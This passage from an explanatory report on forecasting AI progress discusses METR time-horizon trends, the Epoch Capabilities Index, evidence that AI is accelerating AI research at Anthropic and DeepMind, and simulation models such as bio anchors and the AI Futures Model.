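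The slope of the trend is also more reliable than any point on it. Tasks that take people equally long vary a lot in how hard they are for AI, so a suite that happens to include easy ones raises every model's horizon together without changing the growth rate. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, tested this by treating the human times as uncertain, where METR had treated them as exact. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But the horizons themselves could be too high or too low by a factor of 2.3 if the human times shared a systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people. The check also couldn't rule out that METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people. If METR did, long tasks would look shorter than they are, and horizons would be growing faster than the trend indicates.

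### From 16 hours to a working month

If a time horizon grows exponentially, the wait until it reaches a target is the doubling time multiplied by the number of doublings still needed:

T = D × log₂(H*/H₀)

In this formula, T is the time until the horizon reaches the target H*, D is the doubling time, and H₀ is the current horizon. A common target is 167 hours, a month of full-time work.

METR tested an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026 and estimated a 50% horizon of 16 hours. The target of 167 hours is 10.4 times as long, so the horizon has to double about 3.4 times (log₂ 10.4 ≈ 3.4). That takes about 24 months if each doubling takes seven months, or about 12 months if each takes 105 days, a pace in line with the trend since 2024.

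METR's confidence interval for the model was 8.5 to 55 hours, so the table repeats the calculation from each end of that range, counting from March 2026.

| Starting horizon | Doublings needed | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 105 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8.5 hours | 4.3 | 30 months (September 2028) | 15 months (June 2027) |
| 16 hours | 3.4 | 24 months (March 2028) | 12 months (March 2027) |
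| 55 hours | 1.6 | 11 months (February 2027) | 5.5 months (September 2026) |

The dates span two years, and the choice of doubling time matters about as much as the starting point. According to Faisal, recent models such as GPT-6 Astra finish tasks that take a person about a work week. That is well short of a month, even though the earliest date in the table has passed, which counts against the combination of a 55-hour start and the fast trend. A work week is also longer than the roughly 29 hours that a 16-hour horizon in March would have reached by September on the slow trend, which counts against that trend too.

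With a 40-hour week again as the starting point and a doubling time of 3.6 months, the target is 2.1 doublings away, or a little over seven months. That would be spring 2027, counting from September 2026. Kwa and colleagues had extrapolated that horizons would exceed a month between mid-2028 and mid-2031.

Relying too much on the long-run trend has already led an experienced forecaster to underestimate AI progress. In January 2026, when the best model had a time horizon of 5 hours, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra reasoned that the trend since 2019 implied slightly under 20 hours by the end of the year, and raised the median forecast to 24 hours in case the recent speed-up was real. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that within weeks, METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6.

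Requiring an 80% success rate instead of 50% gives a later date. If 80% horizons are one-fifth as long as 50% horizons, the 16-hour model starts at 3.2 hours and needs 5.7 doublings to reach a working month, which would take about 20 months at the fast pace and 40 at the slow one. The formula assumes that D stays constant, which depends on companies continuing to increase computing power and improve their methods. METR's chart covers only some public models, so a company may have a system with a month-long horizon before one appears on the chart.

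### Why METR distrusts horizons above 16 hours

When METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. To estimate a 50% horizon, researchers need tasks both shorter and longer than that horizon, including many that the model usually fails. METR's suite had saturated, and when a model passes nearly every task, the results are consistent with a horizon slightly beyond the longest tasks or one several times longer.

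Even in January, the suite had relatively few tasks that the latest models couldn't do. The interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, and Cotra, who now works at METR, didn't take the 12-hour estimate literally. Small decisions in the analysis also matter more now. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting a statistical mistake cut recent models' horizons by up to 20% but had less effect on earlier ones.

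The human times are least reliable for the longest tasks, which matter most. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and the lengths of the other 26 were estimates. Better timings would take a lot of work. Three people attempting one month-long task would work for about 500 hours in total, a fifth of all the human time behind the original 170 tasks, and some of them might fail to complete it.

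METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) acknowledged that the organisation would have to build longer tasks. On 20 November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues published measurements from an updated suite. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, says the update added tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than those in the original suite, as well as more open-ended tasks, including some that depend on judgement. The exponential trend continued on the tasks that a computer can check. The longer tasks make it possible to fit the curve again, but if most of their lengths are estimates, as in January, the new horizons depend heavily on how well people can estimate the length of tasks that nobody has timed.

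### What the software tasks leave out

METR designed the original tasks to be self-contained, with clear instructions and a result that a program can score. But most jobs involve other people, knowledge built up over years, and results that no program can score.

Background knowledge alone greatly affects how long a task takes. When Kwa and colleagues gave people real repairs from METR's own software, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. AI performance matched predictions based on the contractors' times. A 16-hour horizon is therefore closer to 16 hours of a newcomer's work, which someone who knows the code well might finish in one to three hours.

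METR's suite is also narrow because its tasks are scored automatically. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) notes that reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer. The suite therefore covers the kind of work that developers can most easily train models to do. In later research, METR found that AI agents did substantially worse when people judged the whole result than when a program scored it.

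Results on the judgement tasks in the November update support the same conclusion. METR asked models to design new tests of AI and had its researchers grade the designs. According to Newsroom America, the researchers considered none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. They are improving, though. METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, up from clearly below it a year earlier. But Matt Putz of METR expects trends on this kind of work to remain hard to establish.

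The forecast depends on whether AI is only behind on messy work or also improving more slowly at it. If messy-work horizons are a constant fraction of the measured ones, the forecast date is later by a fixed number of doubling times. If they grow more slowly, the gap widens every year, and the measured trend is little help in predicting when AI will be able to do a whole job.

Kwa and colleagues found evidence for a constant fraction. They scored their longer tasks on 16 kinds of messiness, such as whether the task was novel or the environment changed while the agent worked. Among tasks of the same length, models did worse on the messier ones, but their performance improved at a similar rate on the messier and cleaner halves. Even the messier tasks were scored automatically, so this is only modest evidence that the same holds for ordinary jobs.

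*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) uses figures that OpenAI and Google published about their staff's use of AI to argue that time horizons on messy work are also growing more slowly. At 80% success, time horizons inferred from Epoch AI's index were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure for the same models and 41 times as long as Google's. If the gap stayed at 33 times, horizons on messy work would lag by five doublings, or about a year and a half at 105 days per doubling. But Naam found that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the extrapolations predicted.

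Several things could make the gap look larger than it is. If the companies measured tasks by how long their own staff would take, the contractors' slower times alone could account for a factor of 5 to 18. Some staff requests may be impossible, an objection Naam discusses. If a tenth were, a model would have to succeed at 89% of the rest to reach 80% overall. The larger horizons were also converted from an index rather than measured. None of this explains the slower growth, but four months of data from one company is too little to establish a trend. It seems safest to treat METR's horizon as giving an early date for software work and as weak evidence about anything a computer can't check.

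### How the Epoch Capabilities Index joins benchmarks

Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI) covers more kinds of ability, including mathematics, general knowledge and writing as well as programming. It relies on many models having been run on several of the same tests, so it doesn't need data on how long tasks take people.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) sets out the method. It uses the same kind of logistic curve as Epoch AI's index of mathematical ability, but for whole benchmarks instead of single questions. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%, and the curve is steeper when the benchmark's questions are about equally hard.

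An invented example, with the slope set to 1, shows how overlapping results put models and benchmarks on one scale. Model X takes only an easy benchmark and scores 73%, which puts its capability 1 unit above that benchmark's difficulty. Model Y scores 95% on the same benchmark, which puts it 3 units above. Y also scores 27% on a hard benchmark, which puts it 1 unit below that benchmark's difficulty, so the hard benchmark must be 4 units harder than the easy one. Model Z takes only the hard benchmark and scores 73%, so it is 1 unit above the hard benchmark and 5 above the easy one. Z is therefore 4 units more capable than X, although they never took the same test.

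Real scores never fit together this neatly, so Ho and colleagues estimated the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best matched 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They left out models with scores on three benchmarks or fewer, because such models did little to link the tests together. Estimated capability rose in a nearly straight line over time, even though the calculation used no release dates or amounts of computation. This suggests that the line reflects real progress rather than the method's assumptions.

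The scores determine only the relative positions of models, so whoever builds the scale has to choose its zero point and unit size. According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers represent AI capability, Epoch AI did this by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. A 20-point gain is therefore as large as the improvement from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5.

Joining benchmarks delays saturation but doesn't prevent it. Harder new tests can replace old ones as long as some models have taken both. But nearly every model scores close to zero on a new benchmark, and Ho and colleagues warn that this tends to make the benchmark look harder than it is. This error is most likely to affect the most capable models, because only the newest tests still challenge them.

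A single capability score also hides differences in what models are good at. On a benchmark of programming problems, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than its overall score predicted and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On a benchmark that uses images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. Changing the mix of benchmarks could therefore change the ranking of models with similar scores.

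The ECI and METR's time horizons agree fairly well. Ho and colleagues found that capability on their scale explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of time horizon, compared with a median of 62% for individual benchmarks with enough data. By their conversion, a year of frontier progress multiplied the time horizon by 7.6, doubling it about every four months. This agreement makes it unlikely that METR's fast trend results only from its choice of tasks. It is weaker evidence about office work in general because, like METR's tasks, most of the benchmarks in the index have answers that a program can check.

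### Is the index speeding up?

In November 2026, Epoch AI gave Claude Fable 5.2 a record ECI score of 174, and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly matched it later that month. Epoch AI had scored the previous best model, GPT-6 Astra, at 166 in September and 169 by November. Scores can change like this when Epoch AI recalculates the index with new results, so a difference of two or three points between models means little.

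GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150 by definition. If the trend since September 2024 of 14 points a year had continued, the frontier would have reached 167.5 fifteen months later. It actually rose 24 points, a rate of 19 a year, which puts it between five and six months ahead of the trend.

That is some evidence of a further speed-up beyond the one that came with reasoning models. But it rests on very few models, and two months earlier the record was only about four points above the trend. One strong release can put the frontier above the trend line without changing the line's slope. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reported METR's finding that progress on Anthropic's internal version of the index had been 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, though the cause was uncertain. If the public index reaches the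 high 180s by the summer of 2027, a faster trend will be hard to doubt. A score of about 176 would put the frontier back on the old trend line.

### Bringing in a threshold from outside

The index is as easy to extend as the time horizon. At 14 points a year, the frontier would pass 194 about 17 months after November 2026, and at 19 points a year, about 13 months after. But nobody can describe what a model that scores 194 could do, so people can't judge whether it would make them uncomfortable.

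Lewis (2026) explains in *General capability* that benchmark scores are useful for telling which of two models is better but poor for telling by how much, because a one-point gain doesn't always represent the same increase in capability. The ECI was built to rank and compare models, and no score on it marks a change in how they affect people.

Time horizons have a more meaningful unit, but they don't have a natural limit either. METR measures tasks by how long they take trained specialists. Most adults couldn't write the data-conversion script even in a week, so AI passed the average person at this kind of work some time ago, and no particular number of hours corresponds to "human-level" intelligence. A target of 167 hours is popular because a month is a familiar unit of work, but nobody has found that people become uneasy at that point.

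Someone therefore has to supply the limit in the units of the scale. For time horizons, a pollster could ask whether people would be comfortable with AI that completes a week's, a month's or a year's programming work on its own, and how often it would have to succeed before they objected. For the ECI, researchers could give the same benchmarks to ordinary adults and professionals and place both groups on the index. That would turn "more intelligent than the average person" into a score, but only for the abilities the benchmarks test.

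The translation doesn't have to be very precise to be useful. If a person's limit is somewhere between a one-week task and a ten-week task, the uncertainty is a factor of ten, or 3.3 doublings. That moves the crossing date by less than a year if each doubling takes 105 days, and by almost two years if each takes seven months. On the ECI, an uncertainty of 10 points in the limit moves the date by about eight and a half months at the current trend. The faster AI improves, the less the exact limit affects the date, provided that the limit is on the scale at all.

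## Measurements of AI speeding up AI research

Extrapolating a trend assumes that whatever drove past progress will keep growing as it did before. That assumption fails if AI systems start helping to build their successors, because each better system speeds up work on the next. General-purpose AI would then exceed the level of capability people accept sooner than the trend implies.

This matters more for limits that are further away. The table compares the ECI's trend of 14 points a year with two invented alternatives.

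| Pace of frontier progress | Time to a limit 28 points away | Time to a limit 84 points away |
|---|---|---|
| 14 points a year | 2 years | 6 years |
| 28 points a year | 1 year | 3 years |
| 28 points a year now, with the pace doubling every year | 9 months | 19 months |

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The best evidence on which row is closest to the truth is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. A METR team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team held about fifteen interviews with staff and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training computation, headcount and AI use. They did not try the unreleased models themselves.

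Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were about 1.3 or 3 times. News coverage tended to omit the limit to well-specified tasks. AP (2026), for instance, reported that Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. METR is unsure how far the result applies to broader real-world ability.

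The main published evidence for the doubling is the 1.9-fold acceleration on Anthropic's own version of the ECI, which includes unreleased Anthropic models. METR's 95% confidence interval is 1.5 to 2.8. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that this interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR varied its other assumptions, such as the distribution of task difficulty, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. Including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other developers do.

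Over a single year, a one-off jump can look like an acceleration. Anthropic's Mythos models scored well above their predecessors, and someone who looked only at public models could argue that the underlying pace had not changed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, explains that the internal models rule out a jump alone, because they kept improving quickly afterward. But there may have been both a jump and an acceleration. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart and found that a jump followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one also fits well. A jump brings every later crossing date forward by the same number of months, while a steeper slope brings distant dates forward by more.

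METR guesses that AI caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. It is confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause, but it thinks factors other than AI played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic's staff did not agree on a figure. Brinsa reports that one researcher said hiring was probably the biggest factor, while another described trying far more ideas now that each no longer took a day or two to implement. Progress has also accelerated before without AI researchers. Epoch AI found that reasoning models best explained the earlier speed-up in public data, which included both a one-off jump and a faster trend.

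Outsiders can't check the 80%, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could accelerate other developers. METR could not publish its estimates of algorithmic progress or the details of possible bottlenecks, and it acknowledges that readers have to rely on its judgement more than is ideal. METR took no payment from Anthropic beyond free use of the models for the work. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work. A reader who trusts METR's judgement has good reason to use a speed-up factor of about two, but a much smaller speed-up is still plausible on the published evidence alone.

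### From doubled progress to faster researchers

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more than that, as Cotra argued the day after METR published. Cotra uses three steps to estimate labour uplift, which is how many times faster researchers work with AI than without it.

The first step concerns software, meaning better algorithms and training methods. Growth in effective compute is the sum, on a logarithmic scale, of growth in training computation and gains from software. Suppose software normally supplies a share s of the total and computation supplies the other 1 − s. If the total doubles while computation keeps growing at its old rate, software has to supply 2 − (1 − s), or 1 + s. It used to supply s, so its speed must rise by a factor of

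(1 + s)/s = 1 + 1/s

To double the overall rate of AI progress while computing power grows at its usual rate, software progress must run 3 times as fast as normal if software supplies half of normal progress, and 2.5 times as fast if it supplies two-thirds. In the worked example from Anthropic's scaling policy, software supplies half. Computing power and algorithms each improve 3-fold in a normal year, for a combined 9-fold gain, so two years of progress in one is an 81-fold gain. Computing power still only triples in that year, so algorithms must improve 27-fold, which is three years of ordinary algorithmic progress.

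The second step goes from software to labour. Researchers have to test their ideas, and the tests take computation. Cotra assumes that labour and experiment computation matter equally:

software progress ∝ labour^½ × experiment computation^½

If experiment computation stays the same, the speed of software progress grows with the square root of labour, so making progress 2.5 times as fast takes 6.25 times the labour, and making it 3 times as fast takes 9 times the labour. To allow for uncertainty about the size of the speed-up and AI's share in it, Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 times for software, which gives 4 to 9 times for labour.

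The third step accounts for ideas getting harder to find. Suppose a company normally needs 20% more research input each year (an invented number) to keep software progress steady. At triple speed, it uses up three years of the easier ideas in one, so it needs 1.2³ = 1.73 times the input. Ordinary growth supplies a factor of 1.2, leaving a factor of 1.44 to find elsewhere. If only labour can make up the difference, the uplift has to rise by a factor of 1.44², roughly doubling within a year, to maintain the new pace.

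After several months of faster progress, Cotra therefore puts the necessary uplift at about 10, but stresses that it could be substantially more or less. An uplift of 10 means that Anthropic's researchers get as much done in one day as they otherwise would in ten. This differs from giving each researcher the output of a team of ten, because teams lose time to coordination.

Anthropic's staff gave a similar number. In informal polls in October, they estimated on average that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work.

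### Which assumptions carry the result

The agreement between 10 and 12 is weak confirmation, because small changes to Cotra's starting point greatly change the answer. If overall progress is m times as fast, software progress must be 1 + (m − 1)/s times as fast. The table applies this formula to several of METR's figures, without the adjustment for harder ideas.

| Overall progress | Software progress (s = ½) | Labour uplift (s = ½) | Labour uplift (s = ⅔) |
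|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3× | 1.6× | 2.6× | 2.1× |
| 1.4× | 1.8× | 3.2× | 2.6× |
| 1.9× | 2.8× | 7.8× | 5.5× |
| 2× | 3× | 9× | 6.3× |
| 3× | 5× | 25× | 16× |

METR's plausible range of 1.3 to 3 therefore allows an uplift of anything from 2 to 25, and almost any staff poll result would have fallen within that. When s is ½, counting only the 80% of the acceleration attributed to AI lowers the uplift implied by doubled progress from 9 to 6.8. The uplift also depends on the exponent on labour. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, uses 0.55 instead of ½, which would reduce the 9 to 7.4. An exponent of ⅓ would raise the 9 to 27.

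The assumption that experiment computation stayed on its old path is the most contested. METR ruled out faster growth in the computation used to train models, but that doesn't rule out faster growth in the computation used for experiments. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that a company whose researchers produce ideas faster has a strong incentive to give them more computation to test those ideas. If labour and experiment computation both tripled, software progress would triple too, so the uplift would need to be only 3 rather than 9.

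On Tadepalli's account, AI's share of the acceleration falls below half. With Greenblatt's exponent, labour accounts for 55% of METR's 80%, or 44% of the acceleration, and computation accounts for the other 36%. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of the argument, notes its assumption that extra computation doesn't get more expensive as a company uses more. In practice, extra experiments take chips away from training and from paying customers. For AI to keep its 80%, the cost of additional computation would have to rise about 2.5-fold with each doubling in use.

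Tadepalli's argument affects the estimated uplift more than whether AI caused the acceleration. If Anthropic gave researchers more computation because AI had made them faster, AI still set off the acceleration. But the distinction matters for forecasts, because a company can't keep tripling the computation it uses for experiments if the supply of chips grows more slowly.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues the opposite, that labour accelerated and growth in computation did not. If that is right, the doubling counts against a strong version of the bottleneck argument, in which faster researchers achieve little because they are always waiting for experiments. Davidson still doesn't consider runaway progress inevitable, because a shortage of computation could slow progress later and some algorithms may work only in larger training runs. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up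 the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that finding.

### What companies and their staff report

Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* that its engineers each produced eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years. It called this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity, since lines of code measure quantity rather than quality. Infobae reported in October that the figure had passed 45 times the 2024 level in the third quarter, and that Claude wrote over 90% of Anthropic's code contributions in September.

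Other figures measure work closer to research. Tom's Hardware reported that Claude succeeded at 76% of Anthropic's hardest and least specified coding tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. In a recurring test of making training code run faster, the best result rose from about 3 times the original speed in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026. In September, Anthropic used its own models' ratings to estimate that Claude, under human supervision, had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Nobody outside Anthropic has audited these numbers, and the company filed to go public the same year.

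Even accurate figures about code are a poor guide to the speed of research as a whole. Suppose a researcher spends 60% of the week writing code and the rest reading, planning and interpreting results. If AI made the coding instantaneous and sped up nothing else, the week's work would take 40% as long, an uplift of 2.5. For an uplift of 10, AI would have to cut the total time by 90%. In a note from the summer of 2026, METR staff wrote that the uplift for Anthropic's researchers was plausibly more than 2, well below the eightfold rise in code.

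Staff estimates cover the whole job, but they are unreliable in other ways. The figure of 12 came from emoji polls on Slack, a workplace chat service, and METR treated it as very loose evidence. METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier survey of Anthropic's staff for its small sample, coarse answer options and framing. METR's own past research also showed that well-calibrated answers to such questions are hard to get.

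Respondents may also have different comparisons in mind. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* defines a fourfold uplift as one where a company would be indifferent between having AI and having technical employees who worked four times as fast without it. Someone who votes "12×" may instead be thinking of tasks that would have taken 12 times as long without AI, but that they would never have attempted without it.

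In April, Redwood thought it very unlikely that Anthropic had reached even a fourfold uplift. Mowshowitz reports that Greenblatt expected AI to speed up overall progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. METR's central estimate is well above that range, so the staff reports may have been more accurate than their quality suggested.

### Trials that assign the AI at random

Controlled trials measure AI's effect on speed directly instead of relying on people's own estimates. In METR's first large trial of this kind, which ran from February to June 2025, experienced open-source developers took 19% longer when they were allowed to use AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%; METR, 2026). That result applies to early-2025 tools and programmers working on code they already knew well, so it doesn't conflict with a large uplift at Anthropic in late 2026.

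Many developers refused to take part in a repeat of the trial because they no longer wanted to work without AI, according to *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026). Those who expected the most benefit were probably the most likely to stay away, which would bias the measured speed-up downwards. Cutting pay from $150 to $50 an hour may also have changed who took part. It's also hard to measure the time spent on each task when a developer runs several AI agents at once. Becker and colleagues thought developers were probably faster with AI by early 2026, but considered their data very weak evidence of how much faster.

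METR has since tested a design that doesn't require anyone to work without AI. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that randomly assigned participants one of two Claude models, Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Everyone had eight hours of active working time to speed up the same program for fine-tuning a model. The Fable 5 group took about 4.4 hours to match the Opus 4.6 group's eight-hour result, a 1.8-fold speed-up.

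This is good evidence that newer models help people more, at least on this task. For an uplift of 10 over working without AI, Opus 4.6 would have had to provide one of about 5.6 (10 ÷ 1.8), unless Anthropic's internal models are much more helpful than Fable 5. The pilot counted only active human time, so a research project may take nearly as long as before if most of the calendar time is spent waiting for experiments. The task, making a program faster, is also unusually easy to score.

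### Why Google DeepMind reports something different

In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up from AI, although if AI can double progress at one leading company, it should be speeding up the others as well. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* reported that AI wrote most of DeepMind's production code, while the company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. About 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which DeepMind credited to more computation and organisational investment.

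DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, gave a different view a few weeks later. The News International reported that he called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor in the company's recent gains. The Arabic version of a *Financial Times* interview, *«ديب مايند»: نماذجنا للذكاء الاصطناعي تطور نفسها* (Morris, 2026), has a headline meaning "DeepMind: our AI models are developing themselves".

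Both statements can be true. If ideas are getting harder to find, a company may need more and more help from AI just to keep its old pace, so AI could contribute a lot without the index rising any faster. DeepMind's AI use may also have increased quickly after it collected the October data. But an interview is weaker evidence than a measured index, and the head of an AI company has commercial reasons to describe its models as powerful.

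The October report makes it risky to apply Anthropic's figure to the whole industry, but it doesn't refute METR's finding about Anthropic, since the companies have different models, staff and ways of using AI. But one company's acceleration is enough to speed up the frontier, so the date when AI exceeds the level of capability people accept depends more on the fastest developer than on the average one.

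### Whether Anthropic has met its own threshold

Anthropic's policy sets a threshold at AI progress twice as fast as the best pace the company saw before AI contributed much. In August, Anthropic judged that AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast. Benzinga (2026) reported that Anthropic was less confident in this judgment than before because its tests were saturating. Anthropic was less definite in the private version of the assessment. According to Brinsa, its central estimate was just below 2x, and it considered exceeding 2x plausible. METR calculated 1.97x from one of the indicators in that version.

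METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that its mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Cotra went further in November, concluding that Anthropic had crossed the threshold for dramatic acceleration.

The causal requirement is fairly easy to meet, because AI need only plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling. Even Tadepalli's 44% might be enough. The pace requirement is harder to judge. METR's estimate of 1.9 is slightly below 2, and its comparison period may have been unusually slow for Anthropic, in which case the ratio to the company's best earlier pace would be lower. But the policy also counts acceleration that Anthropic expects and hasn't yet observed. Cotra's conclusion is reasonable, but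 the published numbers are too close to the threshold of 2 to establish it.

### Evidence that could settle the disagreement

More scores on Anthropic's index would help to distinguish a jump from a lasting acceleration. By dprkay's reading of METR's chart, the newer trend is about 29 points a year, which implies about 15 points a year before October 2025. Over six months, the old pace would add 7 to 8 points and the new one 14 to 15, a difference that is hard to explain by chance. The mixed account, with a slope 1.63 times the earlier one, would add about 12 points, so distinguishing it from METR's account would take a year or more. The test also needs new benchmarks, because the existing ones are saturating.

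Comparing companies would help show whether AI is causing the acceleration. If it is, progress should speed up most where AI does the largest share of the research, and DeepMind's index should start rising faster as the company uses more AI. If Anthropic's acceleration came mainly from hiring or from a training method that others haven't copied yet, its progress should slow towards the old trend even as AI does more of the work.

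A longer version of METR's pilot could measure uplift more directly. A company could randomly assign research teams either its newest model or one from a year earlier, give them the same amount of computation for experiments, and compare their results after several months. The comparison would include the time spent waiting, the failed ideas and the choice of what to try next, which an eight-hour task mostly leaves out. The drawback is that half of the teams would have to work without their best tool.

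The easiest evidence to obtain already exists, because Anthropic knows how much computation its researchers have used for experiments each quarter. If that amount followed its earlier trend, doubled progress implies an uplift near Cotra's estimate. If it rose as fast as the researchers' output, an uplift of about 3 could have produced the same doubling.

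## Simulation models of AI progress

A simulation works forward in small steps, so it can include the feedback from AI to AI research that a trend line leaves out. At each step it calculates how much research a company gets done with its staff, chips and current AI, how much that research improves the next model, and how much more of the work that model can take over. The next step starts from those results.

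Most of these quantities are uncertain, so forecasters give each one a range. They draw a value at random from each range, run the simulation to see when it reaches a milestone, and repeat this thousands of times, which is called Monte Carlo simulation. With 1,000 runs, the 100th-earliest date is the 10th percentile and the 500th is the median.

The percentages are only as reliable as the formulas and ranges used to calculate them. Epoch AI describes the outputs of GATE, its simulation of AI automation and the economy, as conditional forecasts. It considers the model more useful for studying general patterns than for producing exact numbers.

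### Biological anchors

Today's simulations build on a draft report that Ajeya Cotra wrote in 2020 and discussed in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021). The report forecast when "transformative AI" would arrive, meaning AI with at least as large an impact as the Industrial Revolution. Cotra first estimated how much computation it would take to train a system comparable to the human brain. For comparison, training GPT-3, the most advanced model of the time, had taken about 10²³ operations, according to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* Cotra then used a growth rate for available computation to calculate when a developer would have enough.

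Suppose the requirement is 10³³ operations (an invented figure), which is ten tenfold increases away. If effective compute grows tenfold every three years, the wait is 30 years. If it grows 50-fold a year, as Anson Ho's central guesses imply for recent years, the wait is about six years.

Cotra's median was 2050. Astral Codex Ten judges that the report's premises held up impressively but that its date was about twenty years too late. Results from a related model suggest that the method was sound but the assumed growth rates were too low. Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model set the requirement in the same way, added the effect of AI automating research, and originally had a median of 2040. The AI Futures Project reports that updating the model with newer data on computation and algorithms, both of which advanced faster than expected, moves its median to the late 2020s or early 2030s.

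Cotra had moved the median to 2040 by 2022. In November 2026, Cotra wrote that if the recent acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year.

### Inside the AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project released its own simulation, the AI Futures Model, in December 2025. It dropped the comparison with the brain because its forecasters thought benchmark trends had become better evidence of how much effective compute the milestones require.

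The model measures capability by effective compute. The forecasters supply the growth of chips and staff, and the simulation calculates the growth of software efficiency. Each milestone requires a certain level of effective compute, and the Automated Coder arrives when the simulated company reaches the level required for it.

Before then, AI can do a share f of coding tasks, which rises along an S-curve as effective compute grows. The curve levels off at 105%, because with a ceiling of exactly 100% there would always be some coding left for people. As AI takes over tasks, the human coders concentrate on the rest. With the default settings, and AI that is effectively instantaneous at whatever it can do, coding output rises by a factor of

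1 / (1 − f)^1.5

Output is 2.8 times as high when AI can do half of the tasks, and 32 times as high when it can do 90%.

Research speed rises much less than coding output. The model takes roughly the square root of extra coding labour, because many coders working in parallel achieve less than one coder working many times as fast. This reduces the 32-fold increase to less than sixfold. The model then combines coding with the computation available for experiments, so a company with plenty of coding labour is still limited by its supply of chips.

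The model treats research judgement, or "taste", separately. A researcher at about the one-in-a-thousand level gets 3.7 times as much value from each experiment as a median researcher. AI's taste improves with effective compute, and AI replaces the researchers it surpasses. The gain is small while AI is better than only the weakest researchers, and grows quickly once everyone relies on its judgement.

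Taste multiplied by the rate of experiments gives research effort, which drives software efficiency, S:

growth rate of S = research effort / S^β

The exponent β sets how quickly improvements get harder to find. If β is 0.5, a company whose software is four times as efficient needs twice the research effort to keep improving at the same rate. Better software raises effective compute, which raises both automation and taste, and the loop repeats. In August 2026 the forecasters accounted for the time a company needs to train a new model before it benefits from better methods, which made the fastest growth less likely.

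Once AI does all the research, the date for any higher milestone depends heavily on whether this loop speeds up or slows down. In 38% of runs with the December 2025 settings of Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, better taste alone made each doubling of research speed quicker than the one before. In the median case, each doubling took 20% longer than the last. If the first doubling takes a year, five doublings take over seven years when each takes 20% longer than the last, but under three years when each takes 30% less time.

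All of this describes AI research. The AI Futures Project translates research ability into general ability only "very roughly", so its dates for AI that matches top experts at nearly everything are less well supported than its dates for an Automated Coder. This weakens forecasts of when AI will exceed the public's limits, because most of those limits concern general ability.

### How long a task an Automated Coder must manage

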